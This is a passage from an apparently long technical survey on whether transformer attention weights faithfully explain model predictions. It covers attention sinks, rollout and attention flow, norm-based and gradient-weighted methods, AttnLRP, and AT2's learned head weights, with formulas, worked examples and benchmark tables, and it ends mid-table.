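The paper's own example is different, because "was" is no reason to call a film bad. Attending to "was" probably still gives a negative rating because its hidden state contains information from "waste" and the rest of the review. The alternative weights refute the claim that the rating was negative because attention went to "waste", since it would have been negative anyway. But the model may still have relied on the word "waste", and settling that requires changing the word.

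Bibal and colleagues cite a stronger version of the objection by Ju and colleagues, who argue that altering the weights is meaningless because the result is no longer a trained model. This seems too strong, since it would also rule out most ablations. The objection is more convincing for weights found by a search. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 numbers to keep a single output steady, and it would be surprising if it failed. The small changes in output after shuffling are better evidence because shuffling involves no search.

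The argument also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training to question answering and inference, but reports that the method didn't produce different attention there. This is a reason not to generalise from film reviews, although another method might still find alternative attention weights for these tasks.

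### Are gradients a fair yardstick?

A low correlation with gradients would count against attention if gradients were known to be right, but Jain and Wallace say explicitly that they don't treat gradients as the truth. Bibal and colleagues describe a later comparison by Neely and colleagues, in which LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, two versions of SHAP and attention agreed only slightly with one another. If the established methods disagree among themselves, attention's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence that attention is wrong.

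Kendall's correlation is also a problem for long texts because it counts every pair of words equally, including hundreds of words that hardly matter. Two methods can therefore agree on the top three words and still get a low value. Jain and Wallace reply that noise from the unimportant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Except on the inference dataset, that correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out, so noise can't explain the whole gap.

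Serrano and Smith's experiment avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't assume that gradients are correct. It compares the two rankings by how many items have to be removed before the decision changes. That makes it the strongest of the 2019 results against using attention as a ranking, although it tests the importance of hidden states rather than words.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

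A transformer has many attention heads and layers, while these models have one set of attention weights just before the output. This difference could make attention a better or worse explanation. Serrano and Smith warned that their results might not hold for such designs, and the exact correlations and removal counts don't apply to transformers.

Mixed hidden states are probably a problem in transformers too. Every layer mixes information between positions, so by the last layer the hidden state above "dull" may contain much information about "acting" and "plot". The comparison between models with and without mixing suggests that attention weights in late layers should be a poor guide to the original words. Direct evidence from transformers also comes from Pruthi and colleagues' results on BERT and from the faithfulness violation test, where raw attention did hardly better than random scores.

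But transformers seem to depend more on their attention weights than the older classifiers did. Bibal and colleagues cite Vashishth and colleagues, who found that attention over a single text in a recurrent classifier behaves like a simple gate. Changing the learned weights did much more damage in translation, in inference between two texts and in networks built on self-attention, as transformers are. So the finding that shuffled weights barely matter may not hold for transformers. Even when a network depends on its attention weights, though, the largest weight may not mark the most important word.

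*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate. Bibal and colleagues also object that most researchers rely on one or two tasks of their own choosing, with different models and definitions, so the results are hard to combine. Anyone who wants to use attention to explain a current model has to test it on that model.

### Attention sinks

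The 2019 experiments didn't address a problem in large language models, where many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention but carries little information. The paper reports that the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. In a model with 15 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received 46.7% of attention on average and 83% in one layer, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

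Su and colleagues also give a formula for detecting sinks. In a text of $L$ tokens, let $A_{i,j}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives token $j$. Then $j$ is a sink if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}A_{i,j}>\tau\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average of these sums over all tokens and $\tau$ is a threshold (unrelated to Kendall's $\tau$). Each token's weights sum to 1, so $\mu$ is always 1. A token that gets 47% of all attention in a text of 1,000 tokens has a sum of 470. Su and colleagues mention a threshold of 1,000, which no token in a text of that length could exceed. Reports of how many sinks a model has are therefore hard to compare without the threshold and the text length.

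A common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when the text contains nothing relevant to that head, so the spare weight goes to the sink. If the value vector at the sink is close to zero, this weight adds almost nothing to the hidden state, even though a heatmap would show almost all the colour there.

The first position is a convenient place for this. In a model that writes from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that other tokens therefore never update the first token's hidden state through attention. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the sink to a circuit in two blocks of the network and found that it needs no meaningful content at that position. If the text starts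 with an ordinary word, a large weight on that word may have nothing to do with its meaning.

Sinks may also be useful to the model. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep hidden states from mixing too much as information passes through many layers. Peng and colleagues found that forming the sink earlier in training improved later performance. Removing a sink can do great damage, even though it reveals little about the answer. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* recounts an experiment by Xiao and colleagues in which a model processing a long stream of text collapsed after they removed the first few tokens from its memory. A removal test could therefore give the sink a very high score because the heads need it to work normally, even if it has no bearing on the answer being tested.

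Not everyone agrees that sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. A first token that can attend only to itself can't contain anything about the image or text that follows. The claim is therefore easier to understand for sinks at later positions, such as image patches.

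Sinks also vary in strength between heads. *Surgery* (2026) finds a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. Newer designs can reduce sinks, for example with a gate that lets a head scale down its output depending on the input. It is therefore safest to measure sinks in the specific model being studied.

Deleting the sink from a heatmap creates a different error. Suppose one head gives the sink a weight of 0.9 and three words 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, while another gives the sink 0.1 and the same words 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. After removing the sink and rescaling, both heatmaps show 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, although the first head gave the words only a ninth as much weight. A heatmap without the sink should therefore show how much weight the sink received.

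### Finding heads and possible sources

Raw weights are still useful for choosing heads to study. Bibal and colleagues report that Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that link verbs to their objects, nouns to their determiners, and expressions to the earlier words they refer to. Vig and Belinkov found that certain groups of heads in the 2019 language model GPT-2 attend to certain parts of speech. These patterns hold across many texts, so they describe how a model tends to behave rather than why it gave a particular answer.

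A head with a regular pattern, such as linking verbs to objects, may also have no effect on the output that someone wants to explain. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recommend using attention maps to generate hypotheses and interventions on heads to test them. In a model with hundreds of heads, the maps can save a lot of work by narrowing down which heads to test first. For example, someone who wants to know how a model resolves the pronoun "she" can start with the heads that attend from "she" to earlier names.

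Weights also show where a head could have got its information. A head copies nothing directly from a position with a weight of exactly zero, which in a left-to-right model includes all later positions. A position with a small but non-zero weight contributes at most that weight times the length of its value vector, so a weight of 0.001 rules out a large contribution only if the value vector isn't very large.

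Even an attention weight of zero applies only to one head at one step. Information from "dull" can move to "plot" in an early layer and from there to the final position in a later one, even if the final position never attends directly to "dull". Showing that a word couldn't have affected the output through attention requires ruling out every such route. Finding one route with substantial weights is much easier, and it shows which heads and positions an intervention could target to test whether the information travelled that way.

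## Turning attention maps into scores for input tokens

A BERT model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 attention maps for every text, but someone explaining a prediction usually wants one score per token. Averaging the maps would give such scores, but the weights in late layers apply to hidden states that mix information from many tokens.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing the weights back through the layers to the original tokens. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer $l$ into one matrix $W_l$, whose row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to all positions. Each position also keeps its existing hidden state, which rollout represents by averaging $W_l$ with the identity matrix $I$ (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). It then multiplies the layers:

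$$\hat{A}_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat{A}_L\cdots\hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1$$

A small example has two tokens and two layers. The first token attends only to itself, so its row is (1, 0) in both layers. The second token's row is (0.6, 0.4) in layer 1 and (0.2, 0.8) in layer 2. Averaging with the identity matrix changes these to (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9). Information from the first token can reach the second position by two routes. It can move in layer 2, which contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, or move in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2, which contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The first token's final share at the second position is therefore 0.37, and the second token's is 0.63.

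The first token's share depends on the assumption that each layer weights old and new information equally. Without the identity matrix, the share would be 0.68. If each layer kept 90% of the existing hidden state, it would be 0.08.

Rollout takes little compute. For one output position, it requires on the order of $dn^2$ operations, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the number of tokens. It uses only the attention weights.

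Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They ranked the words by leave-one-out, replacing each word in turn with a marker for unknown words and measuring how much the prediction changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with this ranking at the last layer was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout.

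The gain was much smaller in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on film-review sentiment, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Gradients are a different measure, but the verb model's correlations with them were also higher, at 0.46 and 0.54. The verb model is probably an easy case because it is small and one word determines the answer in its task.

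Rollout also favours early tokens in models that read from left to right. Suppose the second of two tokens splits its attention evenly between them in every layer. After averaging with the identity matrix, each layer keeps 0.75 of the second token's score on itself and moves the rest to the first token. After 12 layers, the second token has about 0.03 and the first has 0.97, regardless of what the first token contains. An attention sink at the first position strengthens this bias. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before using rollout on such models.

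*AtMan* (2023) reports results for rollout without that correction. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates the attention to a token and measures how the output changes. On images, rollout's scores concentrated on the last two patches.

Even a corrected rollout leaves out what the heads copy and everything the feed-forward layers do. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" to mean only the flow encoded by the multiplied matrices, not how the hidden states actually develop.

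### Attention flow and Shapley values

Rollout treats a weight of 0.3 as a proportion, so exactly 30% moves along that link. Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the weight as a capacity, the most that the link can carry. A token's score is the largest possible flow between it and the output position when every link stays within its capacity and every position in between passes on exactly what it receives.

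In the two-token example, the first token's route through layer 2 can carry 0.1 and its route through layer 1 can carry 0.3, so its score is 0.4. The second token's score is 0.7. The scores add up to 1.1 because the method calculates each one separately, as if the other token weren't using any capacity.

On the verb task, flow and rollout both had a correlation of 0.70 in the last layer, but flow was clearly better in the third, with 0.70 against 0.51 for rollout. However, the computation flow needs grows with $d^2n^4$. A text ten times as long takes 100 times as much work with rollout and 10,000 times as much with flow. *AtMan* describes attention flow as too computationally demanding for large language models.

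A proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, seemed to justify the expense. The Shapley rule behind SHAP averages what a token adds over every order in which the tokens could join a group. According to the proof, attention flows are Shapley values under three conditions:

- All the tokens or hidden states that receive scores are in the same layer.
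- The payoff of a group is the total flow that passes through its members.
- The algorithm computes the flow once, for the whole network, and doesn't recompute it for each group.

Under these conditions, removing a token from a group lowers the payoff by that token's flow, whichever other tokens are in the group. A token's Shapley value is the average of these reductions, so it equals the token's flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that raw attention weights and rollout scores can't be Shapley values for any payoff, except in degenerate cases such as equal attention to everything.

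Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) object in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity later in the network. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third position, which can itself pass on only 0.5. Whichever token joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the Shapley rule would give each 0.25. A maximum-flow algorithm may assign the whole 0.5 to either token. Computing the flow only once avoids the contradiction, but the scores then depend on which of several equally good solutions the algorithm returns.

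Metzger and colleagues repair the proof by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. They admit that this makes the result trivially a Shapley value. Shapley values are useful for dividing up joint effects, but a payoff defined as a sum has no joint effects, so the repair also removes the reason for using them. In both the original and repaired proofs, the payoff is an amount of attention rather than the model's output, so neither proof shows that the scores are faithful.

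Their more practical contribution is a version for left-to-right models. It rescales the flows so that if all attention weights were equal, every token would get the same score regardless of its position.

### Norm-based analysis

Neither rollout nor flow takes account of what a head copies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position $i$ as a sum of vectors,

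$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is what the output-value part makes of the hidden state $x_j$. They score token $j$ by the length of its term, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.2 gives a score of 0.18. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 gives 0.5, so the token with the small weight contributes more.

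This happens systematically in BERT. In 992 passages from Wikipedia, the separator token between paragraphs received very large weights, but its vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also has shorter vectors for frequent words, while its attention weights hardly depend on frequency. A map of raw weights therefore exaggerates the importance of separators and punctuation most.

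Kobayashi and colleagues also trained German-to-English translation models from five random starting points and used attention to match words between the two languages. In the best layer, the error rate against human word alignments was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so choosing the right layer mattered far more than adding the lengths. Comparing the results with human alignments also tests plausibility, since a model may choose a translation using words that people didn't align with it.

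The method needs one run of the model and access to its value and output matrices. It measures the length of vectors but ignores their direction, so it can miss vectors that cancel each other. For example, (3, 0) and (−3, 1) are both at least 3 long, but their sum has a length of 1. Kobayashi and colleagues account for cancellation between heads by adding up a token's vectors from all heads before measuring the length. Contributions from different tokens can still cancel, and a long vector may not affect the output in question. The scores also describe one layer at a time, so they still apply to hidden states that mix several tokens.

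### Gradient-weighted attention

For the review "The acting is good but the plot is dull", rollout, flow and vector lengths give the same map whether the question is why the model might call it negative or why it might call it positive. None of them uses the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, bring it in through gradients. For a chosen class, $\nabla A_l$ measures how much the class score would rise if an attention weight in layer $l$ increased slightly, and $R_l$ is the relevance of that weight, calculated backwards from the output. Then

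$$\bar{A}_l=I+\operatorname{mean}_h\big(\nabla A_l\odot R_l\big)^{+},\qquad C=\bar{A}_L\cdots\bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, the plus sign means replacing negative values with zero, and the mean is over attention heads. The row of $C$ for the position that feeds the classifier contains the token scores.

A simpler variant uses the attention weight in place of $R_l$. Suppose two heads each give "dull" a weight of 0.5, and the gradients for "negative" are 0.8 and −0.6. The products are 0.4 and −0.3, and after replacing the negative one with zero, the average is 0.2. If the gradients for "positive" are the exact opposite, "dull" gets 0.15 for that class too. Averaging the products without removing negative values would give 0.05 for "negative" and −0.05 for "positive". The map therefore depends on the class, but it can still show a word as supporting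 a class that the word counts against.

Chefer and colleagues tested their method on 50,000 ImageNet images with ViT-base, an image classifier. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve was 17.0 for their method, 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for raw attention (lower is better). When they masked the least relevant pixels first, their method scored 54.2 and rollout 53.1 (higher is better). Its maps also overlapped more with the objects in the images, at 62% compared with 55% for rollout. This overlap is weaker evidence, because a model may recognise a dog from its head alone.

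Multiplying the layers contributes little to the gain. Using only the last layer gave 18.0 on the first test, still better than rollout over all layers.

The original method covers only models with one kind of attention. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extends it to models that combine images with text and to encoder-decoder models, such as those for translation. Explaining a generated answer of 200 tokens takes 200 backward passes, one per token, or a single pass if one combined score for the answer is enough.

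Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, put gradient-weighted attention into the Shapley rule. They average the positive products over all heads and layers into a matrix $M$. In the first of their three versions, the payoff of a group of tokens $S$ is

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}M_{c,i}$$

where $c$ is the classification token. Each token adds its own entry whichever others are present, so its Shapley value is simply $M_{c,i}$. As with the repaired proof for attention flow, the Shapley rule has no joint effect to divide. Eggen and colleagues state the general limitation themselves: such scores are only as faithful to the model as the substitute payoff is.

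### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, includes the parts of the network that attention-based scores leave out. It starts with the model's score for one output and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then the layer before, and so on back to the tokens. The aim is to keep the total constant, so that the token scores add up to the output score. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions for transformers skipped the feed-forward parts. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a rule for every kind of layer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main rules.

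In a linear layer, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}=x_iW_{ij}$ to output $j$, and the relevance of $j$ goes back in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. In practice, the denominator (here 3 + 1) also contains a small constant that prevents division by zero. At activation functions and normalisation layers, each entry's relevance passes through unchanged.

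Attention also multiplies two computed quantities, the weights $A$ and the values $V$, to get the output $O=AV$. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each:

$$R_{A_{ji}}=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}R_{O_{jp}},\qquad R_{V_{ip}}=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}R_{O_{jp}}$$

The half that goes to the weights has to pass back through the softmax to the attention scores $Z$. The rule uses a linear approximation of the softmax:

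$$R_{Z_{ji}}=Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}}-A_{ji}\sum_{i'}R_{A_{ji'}}\Big)$$

The method then splits the relevance of the scores, again equally, between queries and keys, and uses the linear rule to propagate it back to the hidden states.

You et al. describe these rules as conserving relevance locally, but for the softmax this holds only if the constant term of the linear approximation is counted. For example, if attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and those weights receive relevances of 3, 1 and 0, the rule assigns the scores relevances of 0.68, 0.02 and 0. These add up to 0.70 rather than 4. The other 3.30 goes to the constant term and reaches no token, so the token scores don't have to add up exactly to the output.

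AttnLRP is efficient because software can run it as one backward pass with modified gradients and multiply the result by the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this implementation. However, someone has to write the modified rules for each model design.

The equal split for products also makes the result depend on how the software groups a calculation. You et al. give the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, then 2, 3 and 4 receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number a score of 24 in both cases.

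An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all relevance through the values. It therefore can't explain why a head attended where it did, and AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete tokens. But You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out in BERT on two film-review datasets. This advantage came mostly from middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be better in early ones. They suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule is the cause, because its linear approximation can badly underestimate the effect of removing a token. Neither result settles which variant is more faithful, since leave-one-out itself misses words that are individually redundant.

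### Filtering heads in vision transformers

Rollout and gradient-weighted attention average the heads in each layer, so a few heads with a clear pattern can disappear among many with nearly flat maps. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, avoid this with a method for image classifiers called RFEM. It runs a separate rollout for each head number $h$ and then filters the result with a threshold,

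$$t_h=\mu_h+K\sigma_h$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values in that head's map, and $K$ sets how strict the filter is. Values that reach the threshold become 1, and all others become 0. If the mean is 0.05, the standard deviation 0.02 and $K=1$, only values of at least 0.07 survive. The final map adds up the filtered maps, each multiplied by the largest value in its head's unfiltered map. A second version, RFEM-Class, multiplies the attention weights by their gradients first.

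They tested the methods on photographs of Mexican buildings, whose architectural style the classifier has to recognise. Recordings of where people looked are also available for 284 of the images. In the table, SAW is another combination of rollout and gradients, and Grad-CAM weights a late layer's activations by their gradients.

| Method | Area when deleting patches (lower is better) | Area when inserting patches (higher is better) | Correlation with gaze |
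| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout | 0.345 | 0.848 | 0.410 |
| RFEM | 0.323 | 0.867 | 0.450 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.282 | 0.878 | 0.489 |
| SAW | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.458 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.325 | 0.867 | 0.447 |
| AttnLRP | 0.315 | 0.552 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.414 | 0.820 | 0.388 |

Filtering improved only slightly on rollout, and adding gradients helped more. The standard deviation of the deletion results across images was about 0.15 to 0.19, far larger than most of the differences between methods. AttnLRP's low insertion result of 0.552 looks odd because its standard deviation was 0.445, close to the maximum possible for numbers between 0 and 1. The method must have done very well on some images and very badly on others, so 0.552 isn't a typical result.

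RFEM also makes the questionable assumption that heads with the same number correspond across layers. For example, it multiplies head 3's attention map in one layer by head 3's in the next, although each layer combines the outputs of all its heads before passing them on. Metzger and colleagues make the same point about flows through single heads, but say that in practice heads tend to keep their roles from layer to layer.

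### Comparisons on language and translation

For large language models, recent results favour AttnLRP over rollout by a wide margin. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) compared five sets of scores on question answering. Higher is better in both columns, and the second shows the effect of removing tokens on the overlap between the generated and the expected text:

| Method | Area under the precision-recall curve | Faithfulness test (text overlap) |
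| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS (the paper's own method) | 0.601 | 0.315 |

The 95% confidence intervals of AttnLRP and MACS overlap in both columns, so neither is clearly better. Rollout is only slightly better than random scores on the first measure.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which language models failed at following instructions, programming, mathematics or agent tasks. On its perturbation test, AttnLRP needed 1.7 tokens on average and the plain gradient 3.7, while CP-LRP was close to AttnLRP. In one case, the model had to write an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style without using commas. The gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", whereas the LRP methods were better at picking out the instruction that mattered for the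 failure. The sample is small, but the cases come from realistic tasks rather than short film reviews.

The same ranking appears with transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), LRP had faithfulness scores of 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140, against 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885 for rollout. The researchers used the same test to choose the best combination of LRP rules for each model, which gave LRP an advantage, but that advantage probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

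Results differ for machine translation. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, extracted attribution maps from two trained translation models and fed them into the attention of a smaller, untrained student model. If a map captures how the source words relate to the translation, it should help the student translate. They tested this on translation from German, French and Arabic into English, either combining the maps with the student's own attention scores (by adding, multiplying or averaging) or replacing the scores with the maps. The maps that helped most came from attention weights, Value Zeroing (which blanks out a token's value vector to see what changes) and a method that multiplies a layer's activations by their gradients. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and several other gradient methods gave smaller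 and less consistent gains.

This isn't strong evidence that attention weights are faithful. The student receives the maps through its attention, so maps that resemble attention have an advantage. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a separate transformer to reproduce each kind of map. The better it reproduced the highest scores of one kind, the more that kind helped the student, and attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. The maps also came from the finished translation, so they could give the student information about text it hadn't yet produced. The experiment suggests that attention weights are useful for aligning words between languages, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' results.

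### Which method to use

Rollout suits questions about routing in an encoder, such as which image patches could have passed information to the classification token through attention. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it this way and notes that the result doesn't depend on which class scores highest. Rollout is a bad default for left-to-right language models because it is biased towards early tokens and has performed poorly in tests. Attention flow is practical only for short texts and small models, and its link to Shapley values is no reason to prefer it.

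Norm-based analysis suits narrower questions about a single head or layer, such as whether a head that attends to a separator copies anything from it. It is also a sensible check on any raw attention map because it takes little computation.

Gradient-weighted attention is a good first choice for explaining a particular class in image classifiers and encoders like BERT, and its simpler variant needs only a standard automatic gradient. For large language models, AttnLRP has the best recent results, but it can be used only if someone has implemented its rules for the model. Its basic form scores single tokens, and a later extension covers pairs. If there are enough ablation results to train on, it is also possible to learn which heads to trust instead of averaging them equally.

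These approximations may be unnecessary for a short text. Scoring a 50-token review with leave-one-out takes only 50 extra runs of the model.

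## Learning from ablations which attention heads to trust

Leave-one-out takes little compute for a short review, but scoring the sentences in a set of retrieved documents can take 500 extra runs for every answer. Finding the passages a language model used for a given statement would take much less compute with attention weights, if it were clear which heads to read.

"Used" needs a definition here because a source that could support a claim may not have caused the model to make it, a distinction drawn in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026). If a model learned in training that Paris is the capital of France, a retrieved passage can support that statement without having affected it. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, call these two relationships corroborative and contributive attribution. Readers need corroborative attribution to check a fact and contributive attribution to explain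 the model.

### Why averaging the heads is unreliable

In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model from 2024, read a report on an American football game and wrote that a kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. As it wrote this, head 4 in layer 19 gave high weights to those three numbers in the report, but two other heads gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words. When the researchers averaged all the heads, a seemingly arbitrary token got the highest score. *RCStat* (2025) shows the same problem within a single layer, where the best head picked out the correct number but the average also marked several unrelated tokens.

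Averaging attention weights across heads can make a passage look more important than it is. Suppose head A gives three passages total weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and head B gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The averages are 0.35, 0.10 and 0.35, so the first and third passages look equally important. If only head A copies anything relevant to the statement, the third passage's score is too high.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that in earlier work averaging was nearly as good as ablation for some models and very inaccurate for others. Someone with a new model can't tell which case applies without running ablations.

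### How AT2 fits the head weights

Attribution with Attention, or AT2, is Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method for learning how much to rely on each head. For a statement $Y$ and a source $s$ (a token, sentence or passage), it adds up the attention that head $h$ gives to the tokens in $s$ and averages over the tokens of the statement:

$$a_h(s)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j\in Y}\sum_{i\in s}A^{(h)}_{ji}$$

The source's score is then a weighted sum over all heads in all layers:

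$$w(s)=\sum_h\theta_h\,a_h(s)$$

The coefficients $\theta_h$ are all that AT2 learns. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it needs 1,024 of them.

To collect training data, the researchers had the model answer 2,000 prompts and then ran 32 random ablations for each. Each ablation removed each context token with probability 1/2 by making all heads in all layers ignore it. After each ablation, they measured the probability $p$ that the model would still write the same sentence.

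AT2 predicts the result of an ablation by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. Training adjusts the coefficients so that, across the 32 ablations of a prompt, these sums correlate as closely as possible with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This transformation stretches probabilities near 0 and 1, which suits a linear prediction better. The coefficients start equal, so training begins from the plain average.

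In the example with two heads, suppose the statement has a probability of 0.8 when passages 1 and 2 remain, and 0.1 when passages 2 and 3 remain. With equal coefficients, both predicted values are 0.45, which doesn't explain the difference. Coefficients of 0.9 for head A and 0.1 for head B give passages 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.15. The scores of the remaining passages then add up to 0.65 and 0.25, in the same order as the probabilities.

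Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every coefficient would fit equally well. A score of 0.55 therefore doesn't predict any particular drop in probability. AT2 can rank the passages behind a statement, but Madsen and colleagues require testing predictions against a fixed tolerance. Testing AT2 that way would first require a few ablations to convert its scores into drops in probability.

Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text then takes no ablations. Fast attention software often doesn't store the attention weights, but AT2 can recompute them from the hidden states in less than half the time of one run. The main alternative, ContextCite, fits a separate linear model to each new example and needs at least 32 ablations each time for similar accuracy. At that rate, ContextCite would use as much compute as AT2's training after about 2,000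 answers, so for a few dozen answers it makes more sense to run the ablations directly.

### Tests against averaging and ablation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of six datasets. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles (CNN DailyMail) and answered questions from supplied text (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO). DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, answered questions from DROP and Global Opinions QA, where the sources included the model's own intermediate reasoning.

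One measure was the drop in the statement's log-probability after removing the five highest-scored sources. The other was the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results of random ablations. On both, AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients, and about as well as ContextCite did when it used a substantial number of ablations. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did poorly. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients trained on the task itself.

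These tests somewhat favour AT2 over averaging, because AT2 learned from the same kind of ablation that the tests use. They show that AT2 predicts the effects of ablation well on new texts, but can't establish whether ablation was the right standard. AT2 also has the same problems as ablation, including its reliance on unnatural texts.

Pruning the context is a more practical test. Each HotpotQA question needs facts from two passages, which are mixed in with irrelevant ones. The model answered once, AT2 scored the passages, and the model answered again with only the highest-scoring ones. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning with averaged attention or with ContextCite's method using 32 ablations. Giving the model only the two correct passages, which shows how much a perfect selection would help, also improved performance substantially over the full context.

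Better answers are indirect evidence of faithful attribution, though. If an irrelevant passage misled the model before pruning, a faithful score for that passage would be high, and pruning would keep it.

### Learning from human highlights

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also trains a scorer on attention patterns, but its targets are words that people or another language model marked as reasons for a label. The scorer, ExpNet, explains classifications by BERT. For each token, it takes two numbers from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, the attention from the classification token to that token and the attention in the opposite direction. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units turns these 24 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

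Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. The tasks were sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the training highlights for SST-2 and CoLA, while people marked all the test sets. The F1 scores for agreement with the human highlights were:

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
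| Random tokens | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Averaged attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
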